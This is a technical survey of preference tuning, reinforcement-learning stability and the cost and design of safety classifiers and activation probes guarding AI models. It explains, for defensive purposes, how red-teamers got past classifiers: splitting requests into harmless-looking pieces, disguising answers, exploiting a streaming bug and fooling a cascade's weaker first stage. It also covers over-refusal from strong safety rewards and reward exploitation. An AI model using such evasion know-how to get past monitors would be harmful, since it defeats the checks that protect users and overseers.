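In the usual model of preference data, a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ as in the DPO loss. The Z(x) term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. The negative log of that probability is the DPO loss introduced earlier, −log σ(β · [...]), where the bracket is log(π/π₀) for the preferred answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one.

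The loss implies a 95% probability that the preferred answer is better when β times the bracket reaches about 2.9. That requires a bracket of about 2.9 when β is 1, 29 when β is 0.1, and 290 when β is 0.01. With a low β, training therefore keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart long after the model ranks the right one higher.

### New preference methods against a tuned baseline

Papers that introduce a variant of DPO generally claim that it works better. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) warns that earlier researchers may have underestimated how much tuning matters and so reported weak baselines. It describes preference methods, especially DPO, IPO and SimPO, as extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

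DPO's variants look less impressive when every method is tuned. *PORT* (2024) tuned four methods separately and extensively on the same preference pairs. DPO scored 58.9% on GSM8K, ahead of IPO (56.4%), ORPO (55.4%) and KTO (54.6%).

Li ran a broader comparison of DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8%. After correcting for 19 comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%. ORPO averaged 53.9%, but five seeds were too few to confirm a lead of that size under such a strict threshold, so the result doesn't show that the variants are all equivalent. Li also used the same settings for every method, including a β of 0.1, instead of tuning each one. That was probably unfair to SimPO, for which *Pre-DPO* (2025) considered only β values of 2.0 and 2.5.

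*Pre-DPO* gives an idea of how many runs fair tuning takes. Its search for DPO covered seven values of β at a fixed learning rate, then four learning rates for each of the best two values, for a total of 15 runs. SimPO needed 20 because it has an extra setting. Comparing ten methods this way would take at least 150 runs, before repeating any with new seeds.

For most teams, it makes sense to start with plain DPO and focus their tuning on the learning rate, β and the data. The evidence comes mostly from math problems and fairly small models, so a safety team should still test an alternative if it has a specific reason to expect an improvement. It should also check that different seeds produce different runs. Li discovered late that a bug had made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs, which looks like perfect stability in a results table.

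### Same weights, different probabilities

Reinforcement learning has another source of instability, which may not be apparent from a paper's settings. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts, and separate training code computes the gradients. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and use different GPU routines, so their rounding errors differ. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem that August, after finding tokens to which the engine assigned a probability of 1 and the training code assigned 0.

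Standard policy-gradient methods are on-policy, which means they assume that the model in training generated the rollouts. Let π(y) be the probability of an answer according to the trainer, μ(y) its probability according to the engine, and g(y) the gradient contribution from that answer. The trainer needs the average of g under π, but its samples come from μ. Multiplying and dividing by μ(y) gives

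Σ π(y) · g(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · g(y)

The trainer can use the engine's samples if it weights each one by the importance ratio ρ = π(y)/μ(y). Without this weight, training is unintentionally off-policy.

A model generates an answer token by token, so ρ is the product of the ratios for every token, and small errors accumulate. Suppose the two log probabilities for a token differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% of the probability, independently for each token:

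| Tokens in the answer | Standard deviation of log ρ | Factor by which ρ typically varies | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 32,000 | 1.79 | 6.0 | 4% |

The last column estimates the share of rollouts that still contribute after weighting. It is 1 divided by the average of (ρ/average ρ)², as defined in *training inference mismatch*, a page in the documentation of the Swift training library. At 32,000 tokens, a few rollouts would dominate the update, but a pilot with short answers wouldn't show the problem.

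*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that this mismatch alone can ruin a run. It introduces VeXact, an engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on a math competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, they rose to 0.753 and 0.534. This precision makes VeXact somewhat slower, so its main use is diagnosis.

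Large pipelines add a second gap because, to keep GPUs busy, they let the engine generate rollouts with weights that are several updates old. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates the two gaps by also computing each token's probability with the trainer's code and the engine's old weights. The rounding gap stayed roughly constant during training, but the gap from old weights grew, because each biased update increased the next one. A correction can work for one gap and fail for the other. When the engine rounded to 8 bits, a method called score centering kept a small model about as close to normal training as two normal runs are to each other. The model ended 32 times as far away with the same method when the engine kept its initial weights for all 40 steps.

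### Correcting or removing the mismatch

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which several libraries, including verl and OpenRLHF, soon adopted. TIS weights each token's gradient by min(ρₜ, C), where ρₜ is that token's ratio and C is a cap. If C is 2, a token with a ratio of 20 gets a weight of 2 instead of 20, so it can't dominate the update. The cap introduces some bias, because the capped tokens count for less than they should. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the extra pass through the model to compute the ratios adds about 25% to the cost of training.

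Qi and colleagues argue that the number format is the root cause of the mismatch. Most developers train in BF16, which uses 8 of its 16 bits for range and 7 for precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 uses 5 bits for range and 10 for precision, so its next number after 1 is about 1.0010. In their measurements, FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. FP16 can't represent very small gradients, but training libraries already solve this by multiplying the loss by a large number and later dividing the gradients by the same number.

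A test of switching from BF16 to FP16 used 1,460 math problems that a small model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100%. In BF16, the GRPO algorithm peaked at 73% and then collapsed, and adding TIS only raised the peak to 82%. A stricter method that discards whole answers with a high ratio was stable, but it learned slowly and stopped at 95%. With FP16, training reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Some published advantages of one algorithm over another may therefore reflect how well each tolerates rounding errors.

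Later results for FP16 are much less impressive. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared corrections on three mixture-of-experts models, with three seeds each. The figures are average accuracies on five math benchmarks:

| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
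| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop (ignores tokens with extreme ratios) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS (the paper's own method) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Like TIS, CIS caps the ratio, but it uses a tighter cap for tokens the model is confident about. A badly chosen cap can do a lot of harm. When Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 on the first model, average accuracy fell to 8.9, far below the model's starting accuracy.

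Model architecture probably explains part of the disagreement over FP16, although Qi and colleagues also saw gains on a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can make the trainer and the engine select different ones, which affects every later layer. Higher numerical precision makes this rarer but can't rule it out. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes routing replay, which records the engine's selection of experts and reuses it in the trainer. The pipeline then has to store and transfer those selections for every token. Replay also doesn't correct the mismatch that arises when the engine uses older weights than the trainer.

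A team with a dense model could reasonably try FP16 first, and one with a mixture-of-experts model could start with routing replay and a moderate cap. Whichever fix a team uses, it should test the finished model in the engine that will serve users. TIS and similar methods correct the gradient but still optimize the model as the trainer computes it, and Qi and colleagues think this reduces performance in deployment.

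### Which choices survive scaling

The largest public study of these choices is by Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted a curve to each recipe:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

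Short pilots can mislead because they mostly measure how fast a recipe improves. Suppose two invented recipes both start at 0.30 with B equal to 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches its midpoint at 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its midpoint at 3,000. The fast recipe leads 0.41 to 0.38 after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails 0.51 to 0.56 after 16,000. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern with batch size, where smaller batches could look better early but later fell behind larger ones.

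Most details Khatri and colleagues tested, such as how to average the loss or normalize rewards, mainly affected how fast performance improved. The type of loss and numerical precision affected its ceiling. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, in both the engine and the trainer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This change made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place, but helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Khatri and colleagues keep such features as insurance, which seems right for a team that can't test every combination at full size.

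With the final recipe, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the result at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found extrapolation reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. A safety team can fit a curve to the first half of a run in the same way, but the ScaleRL experiments rewarded only correct answers to math and coding problems, so refusals and harmful answers may not follow such a smooth curve.

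### Adding a safety objective to a shared run

A safety reward can make a model refuse too much even if the reward is accurate on average. Suppose a harmless, useful answer earns 1, a harmful one earns −λ, and a refusal earns 0. If the grader will judge an answer harmful with probability p, answering earns (1 − p) − λp on average, so the model does better by refusing whenever

p > 1/(1 + λ)

The model should refuse when the risk of harm exceeds 50% with λ at 1, 10% with λ at 9, and 1% with λ at 99. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process could easily have a 1% chance of being misjudged as harmful, so a λ of 99 could lead the model to refuse it. The team can reduce such refusals by lowering λ, but the model will then tolerate more harm. Improving the grader on harmless requests that sound dangerous reduces refusals without that tradeoff.

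Meta measured this effect for Llama 2 by adding different amounts of safety data to a fixed set of helpfulness data. More safety data generally led to more false refusals. The rate never exceeded about 0.05% on ordinary requests, but it ranged from 15% to 27% on harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. A team that tests only ordinary requests would miss the problem.

Reinforcement learning on human preferences can also reduce a model's capabilities. OpenAI found that it lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language benchmarks. Raising the KL coefficient didn't fully restore the scores and reduced the reward. Mixing in some pretraining text worked better. More recent results are encouraging but come from training on mathematics and code. Li's 1.5-billion-parameter models stayed within 0.3 points of the original on general benchmarks, and Khatri and colleagues trained one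 model on mathematics and code together, with steady progress on both.

Settings that are harmless in a math-only run can cause problems in one that mixes math and safety prompts. ScaleRL divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the average for that prompt) by the standard deviation across the whole batch. If half the batch is safety prompts with advantages of ±5 and half is math prompts with advantages of ±0.5, the standard deviation is about 3.6. The safety advantages become ±1.4 and the math ones ±0.14, so the math prompts have a tenth of the influence of the safety prompts. Normalizing each prompt separately, or putting the rewards on the same scale first, avoids this.

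ScaleRL also permanently drops any prompt that the model gets right at least 90% of the time. This saves compute in mathematics, where easy problems tend to stay easy. But a model that refuses a dangerous request at one point in training may stop refusing it after another thousand updates on other tasks, and the prompt that could correct this would already be gone. Safety prompts should be exempt from this filter.

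Each place to put safety training in the pipeline has drawbacks. Safety training during supervised fine-tuning takes few resources and is easy to revise, but every later stage can erode it. Reinforcement learning stages that use a KL penalty should erode it less than those that don't, because the penalty pulls the new model toward a reference model that already refuses dangerous requests. If safety training comes last, no later stage can undo it before release, but any over-refusal or lost capability it causes will also remain in the released model. Mixing safety prompts into the main reinforcement learning run lets the model learn the objectives together, but brings the scaling problems described above.

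These arguments are based on how the objectives work, and a team would have to test them on its own pipeline. The most cautious plan is to start with supervised examples, keep a modest share of safety prompts in each later stage, and pair those prompts with harmless lookalikes. The team should also measure refusals and harmful answers after every stage. In the Olmo pipeline, for example, testing only at the end would have shown the rise in sycophantic agreement but not that it began with DPO.

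### Warning signs and stopping rules

A collapsing run wastes compute until someone notices, so the team should agree on what to monitor before training starts. Swift can log the mismatch statistics without applying any correction, which makes them easy to add to an existing run.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between engine and trainer keeps growing | The run is heading for collapse | Pause; check precision and expert routing |
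| Effective sample size falls below one half | The engine's weights are too old | Copy the current weights to the engine |
| Average answer length jumps | Training is becoming unstable | Lower the learning rate |
| Reward rises while a separate judge's ratings fall | The model is exploiting the reward | Stop; fix the reward model |
| The model refuses more harmless lookalikes | The safety reward is too strong | Reduce its weight or add harmless examples |

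The first three have some experimental support. Qi and colleagues found that every algorithm that collapsed showed a growing mismatch first. The threshold of one half comes from Li, Zhou and Lan, whose importance-weighted run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model went wrong at the step where it crossed that threshold. That result comes from one small model on one arithmetic game, so the exact number may not apply to other setups. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats a surge in answer length as an early warning and reports that cutting the learning rate at that point stabilized training.

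A steady KL estimate is weak evidence that a run is stable. In one of the VeXact experiments, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps while the KL between the updated model and the previous one stayed nearly flat. The reward then partly recovered, which could have persuaded someone to continue the failing run for another thousand steps, but it dropped again after about step 1,610 and was close to zero by step 1,665.

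Stopping rules are easier to follow if they refer to numbers that the team chose in advance. A workable set might be:

1. Stop at once if the loss or gradients become infinite or undefined.
2. Stop if the held-out score stays below its best value at two evaluations in a row by more than seeds normally differ. For ScaleRL, three repeated runs put the margin of error on the ceiling at about 0.02.
3. Stop if false refusals or harmful answers exceed the release limit at two evaluations in a row, even if the reward is still rising.
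4. After a stop, go back to a checkpoint from before the first warning sign, and change one thing before restarting.
5. If the restarted run fails in the same way, return to a smaller model and look for the cause there.

The checkpoint with the highest reward is often the wrong one to release. The team should pick from the checkpoints that meet every limit, so it needs to save checkpoints often enough to have a choice.

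## Fitting a classifier into the compute and latency budget

A developer who relies on a classifier pays to run it every time someone uses the model. Kramár and colleagues warn that the obvious design, in which a comparable model checks every exchange, could double the cost of serving. The actual cost depends on how much text the monitor generates. If it outputs only a one-word verdict, nearly all its computation is prefill, which is efficient, so it may cost less than the model it checks. A monitor that reasons at length before each verdict can cost more.

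A single check in this design costs very little, but the developer pays for checks on all traffic. A company that spends $1 billion a year on serving could spend almost as much again on these checks, mostly to look for weapons development in harmless requests, such as those for help with a spreadsheet.

### What delays the user

Some checks use extra compute without adding latency. An input classifier can run on its own GPUs while the main model processes the prompt, and if it finishes first, it doesn't delay the answer. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) points out that small separate classifiers therefore needn't increase the time to first token. Appending a question such as "is this request harmful?" to the prompt and running the main model on it does add delay, because the model has extra tokens to process.

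Checking the output is harder. Suppose the model generates 50 tokens a second and an answer has 500 tokens. The developer has three options:

- Hold the whole answer until the classifier has checked it. The user sees nothing for at least 10 seconds.
- Hold back a small batch, say 16 tokens, and release it after the check. The user waits about a third of a second longer at the start, plus the time for the check. After that the text arrives at its normal speed, as long as the classifier keeps up.
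- Show every token at once and stop the answer when the classifier fires. This adds no delay, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

If a separate classifier checks tokens before the user gets them, even a fast one delays the output by at least one forward pass (one run through its network). A probe avoids this delay because it can compute its score while the main model is generating.

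| Check | Delay before the first token | Delay during the answer | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier, in parallel | None if it finishes before prefill | None | One pass over the prompt |
| Output classifier on the finished answer | The whole generation time | None | One pass over the answer |
| Streaming output classifier | At least one forward pass | A small constant lag | One pass over the answer |
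| Streaming exchange classifier | At least one forward pass | A small constant lag | One pass over prompt and answer |
| Activation probe | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

Developers don't seem to have published delays in milliseconds for the systems below, so a team has to measure its own. It should measure the slowest 1% of requests as well as the average, because some designs slow down only a small share of traffic.

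Streaming also leaves less room for mistakes in the serving code. While Anthropic was testing its first classifiers, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every forbidden question. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

The prototype in that test was close to the naive design. Anthropic fine-tuned its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to protect the same model. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

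Anthropic fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku into an input classifier and a streaming output classifier that it could deploy. On synthetic jailbreaks, they cut the attackers' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked more attacks and cost less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to classify without fine-tuning, so a team should probably fine-tune a small model before trying anything more elaborate.

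These classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of inference. Anthropic calculated this by applying its costs per input and output token to a random sample of real queries, assuming an efficient implementation that caches prompts. A team that reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn would pay more.

As an answer is generated, the output classifier scores at each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. Since the system never reverses a decision to stop, only the highest score so far matters. Training on that running maximum would match how the system uses the scores, but only one token in each answer would then contribute to the gradient, which can make training unstable. Anthropic started by training on every token's own score and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters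 of training.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions together spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got past all eight, and one of the four had a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.

### Checking the answer together with the question

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the design itself. Some attackers split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question.

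Anthropic responded by replacing both classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Caching the conversation keeps the compute manageable, but the classifier then needs memory for its own KV cache. The change required no new training method, because Anthropic found that its input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges and reused it.

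The exchange classifier more than halved the number of serious vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per attempt. It also used about 50% more compute than the 2025 design, because it processed the output with a Haiku-sized model instead of the smaller one Anthropic had been using.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

To bring the cost down, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front. In this cascade, the first stage checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to the second. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a fraction f of traffic, the average cost is

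c₁ + f · c₂

Anthropic's first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's cost as the unit, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Reducing escalations further would hardly help:

| Cost of first stage | Share escalated | Total cost | First stage's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 0.433 | 77% |
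| 1/3 | 5% | 0.383 | 87% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 0.333 | 100% |
| Almost 0 | 10% | 0.100 | Almost 0% |
| Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | Almost 0% |

If the first stage of a cascade uses a third as much compute as the full classifier, the cascade can reduce compute by at most a factor of three. Larger savings require a first stage that uses much less compute.

Anthropic reports that the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the new second stage, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran on an improved pipeline. By itself, it used about a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, less than the 2.3 that the formula gives (1/0.433), possibly because the published figures are rounded. A team that copies the cascade but keeps its old model and serving code should expect to save about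 half of its classifier compute rather than four-fifths.

A first stage can fire fairly often, because a false alarm there triggers a second check and doesn't block anyone. Missed attacks are a bigger concern, because the second stage can't catch what the first lets through. If the first stage catches 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 90%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues warn that good results on a fixed test set may not hold up for a cascade, since an attacker who learns to fool the weaker model doesn't have to fool the stronger one.

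### A linear probe as the first stage

The main model does most of the computation needed to interpret a conversation before it answers, and a probe reuses the resulting activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model with L layers, each producing d activations per token, a probe on all layers needs about 2Ld operations per token.

Anthropic illustrates this with Google's Gemma 3 27B, calculating about 377,000 operations from 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The model's published configuration has 62 layers and a width of 5,376 (the older Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers), which gives about 667,000 operations. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, because a small separate classifier built on Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion operations per token, about 12,000 times the corrected figure. Neither count includes extracting activations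 from the inference engine, which is a separate engineering problem.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had earlier compared several ways to reuse the main model's computation. They classified prompts about biological weapons and used separate models of various sizes for comparison. Some of the compute figures are only illustrative because the architecture is confidential.

| Method | Cost as a share of the main model's | Detection about as good as |
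|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average of scores | 0.1% | A separate model costing between 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | A separate model costing between 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | A separate model costing 25% |

Averaging over a whole prompt does badly on long inputs because harmless text outweighs a short dangerous passage. The retrained layer is the most interesting alternative to a probe, but it needs the added question, which delays the first token. None of these classifiers had faced attackers targeting them directly.

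The probe Anthropic put into production gives a score at every token t:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers, and w and b are learned. A score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm. During training, Anthropic averages the scores over the last 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one stray token scores 8, the average is about −1.4, and the stray token doesn't trigger a flag. In deployment, a moving average does the same job and requires storing only one number per conversation.

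Training raises the same difficulty as with the output classifier, because each label describes the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a page of innocent text, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that page as harmless. Anthropic's solution is to weight the loss at each token by

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores (Anthropic uses 1). Suppose an exchange has just three positions, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3. The third position then gets 99.8% of the weight. The loss depends on the true label as follows:

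| | The exchange is harmful | The exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.69 | 1.03 |
| Weights from the formula | 0.06 | 3.04 |

Equal weights heavily penalize the probe for correctly classifying the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. The new weights remove nearly all of that penalty. They also triple the penalty for a confident false alarm, which makes sense in streaming because a single flag ends the answer.

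Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Removing the averaging, removing the weighting, or using fewer layers each made it worse. The weighting worked better than the 2025 method of gradually shifting to a running maximum. The finished probe outperformed the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the second stage, which uses much more compute.

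However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so Anthropic doesn't refuse anything based on the probe alone. When the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers gave more similar results, and combining those helped less. In Google DeepMind's cascade, the probe also settles the cases it scores as clearly harmful, and a language model handles only the uncertain ones.

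### Comparing the four systems

Anthropic's comparison of its four systems sets the cost of the previous generation, its own implementation of the 2025 design, at 100:

| System | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
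| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counts as serious if it gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

The advertised 40-fold saving in compute, which also appears in Anthropic's abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, is relative to the exchange classifier (150/3.5 is about 43). Anthropic presents that design as an intermediate step, and it used the most compute of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold. In the last step, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute itself, so the formula's total falls from 0.433 to 0.055. That is a factor of 7.9, the same as in the published figures.

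Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the earlier one. But the 23.7% is measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 1% against traffic on Claude Opus 4, a larger model. A classifier that adds 5% to the cost of running one model adds 25% for a model that costs a fifth as much to run. The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, where its overhead is probably higher than 1% but still small.

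The evidence for robustness is weaker than the evidence for compute savings. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so the final system's lead could be luck. Anthropic also changed the protected model, the rewards and half of the questions between rounds. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The results support the conclusion that Anthropic greatly reduced compute use with no sign of lost robustness.

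Much of this depended on infrastructure work, for both the 2025 and 2026 systems. The 2025 paper credits five people with implementing or supporting the streaming output classifier alone. Anthropic lists reliable infrastructure as a security requirement because infrastructure bugs had created working jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade but divides the work differently. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the safeguards on a coding model, a fast classifier first checks only whether the content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about which category of OpenAI's cyber policy the content falls into, if any, and the result determines whether the user may see it.

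A topic is easier to recognize than an attack, and the first stage needs no retraining when the policy on harmful requests changes. But it also escalates legitimate work. If 20% of a coding service's traffic concerned security, a filter that caught 90% of it would send at least 18% of all traffic to the second stage, more than three times the share that Anthropic's probe escalates. The second stage also writes out its reasoning, which takes more time and compute than producing a score. OpenAI doesn't give the share it escalates, the delay or the cost, so its system's efficiency can't be compared with that of Anthropic's.

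OpenAI does report accuracy. It set the topic filter's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor performed as follows:

| | Share of risky content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Most flags in this test were therefore wrong. Results on ordinary traffic may be quite different, because OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI limits the harm from mistakes by sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and by tracking each account's flags over time.

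Red-teamers broke this monitor more often than Anthropic's. They found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and another 2,151 hours produced 132 confirmed cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. These results don't show that OpenAI's design is worse, because the tests used different questions and standards of success. The line between allowed and forbidden requests is also harder to draw in cybersecurity than for chemical or biological weapons, because attacking and defending a computer system take much the same knowledge.

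### Working back from a budget

A team can work backward from its compute limit with the cascade formula to rule out designs before building them. Suppose the main model uses 100 units of compute, a good classifier would use 15 if it checked everything, and the team has limited classification to 2. A first stage that uses a third of the classifier's compute takes 5 units, which exceeds the limit even if it never escalates anything. If the first stage is a probe that uses almost no compute, the team can escalate up to 2/15 of traffic, or about 13%.

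That calculation uses averages, but the second stage needs enough capacity for peaks. If an attack or a news story raises the share of suspicious requests from 5.5% to 16.5%, the second stage needs three times as many GPUs, or a queue forms. Escalation late in a conversation can also be slow. If the probe first fires after 30,000 tokens, the second-stage classifier has to process all of them before it can give a verdict, unless it has already cached them.

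The team also has to decide whether to hold back or release an answer when its check fails or times out. Holding it back means that a classifier outage also takes down the product, while releasing it unchecked gives attackers a reason to overload the classifier. OpenAI reports that its monitors are more than 99.9% reliable. If that means the share of requests they process successfully, a service with 10 million requests a day could still have up to 10,000 failures daily. It would be reasonable to hold an answer back when the probe's score is high and release it otherwise, and to test both cases before launch by switching off the second stage.

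## Training an activation probe that works on real inputs

A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of serving a model, but it can do well in testing and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues give the fullest public account of this problem. They developed their cyberattack probes on inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The Gemini task and its test sets

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe on activations from a single layer, halfway through the model. They list 3,175 training prompts, none of them long: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks.

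Every test set differed from the training data in some way:

- For ordinary harmless prompts, the training data came from one Google product and the test data from another. The test set contained only coding requests, while the validation set (used to choose settings) contained none.
- Security experts wrote harmless questions that look like attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.
- Some multi-turn conversations turned malicious after several turns, while others seemed headed that way but stayed harmless.
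- The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by attaching whole code repositories to a coding request. For long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.
- For one set of jailbreaks, the researchers applied published techniques to known attacks. For another, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack inside a story, and a grader checked that the model's answer was still harmful.

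The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 candidate long attacks because they were built around requests that also appeared in the short training data.

### Turning token scores into one decision

A probe can score every token, but the system needs one decision per prompt. Let x_j be the activation at token j of a prompt with n tokens. The simplest design averages a linear probe's scores, with learned weights w:

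Mean: (1/n) · Σ w · x_j

The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives y_j. Learned weights v turn this into a token score, s_j = v · y_j. Some designs also learn weights q for how much each token should count, a_j = exp(q · y_j). The three main ways of combining the scores are:

Attention: Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j

MultiMax: the largest s_j in the prompt

Rolling window: the largest value of Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j over any 10 consecutive tokens

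These are the formulas for one "head." Most of the probes in the study had ten, each with its own weights.

Suppose harmful tokens score 8, harmless ones score −1, and the system flags any prompt above 0. The attention probe gives each harmful token about 400 times the weight of a harmless one (e⁶). Here is what happens to a harmful passage of 100 tokens, and to a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 8 but gets ordinary weight:

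| Prompt | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in 300 tokens | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Same passage in 900,000 tokens | −1.0 | −0.6 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless, 900,000 tokens, one stray | −1.0 | −1.0 | 8 | −0.1 |

In the long prompt, the mean is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless text. Attention works on longer prompts than the mean does, but it fails here too because 900,000 tokens of small weight together outweigh 100 tokens of large weight. MultiMax catches the passage at any length but also fires on the stray token. The rolling window averages out the stray token, but only because that token has ordinary weight. If the stray token had the weight of a harmful token, it would raise the window's score to about 7.8.

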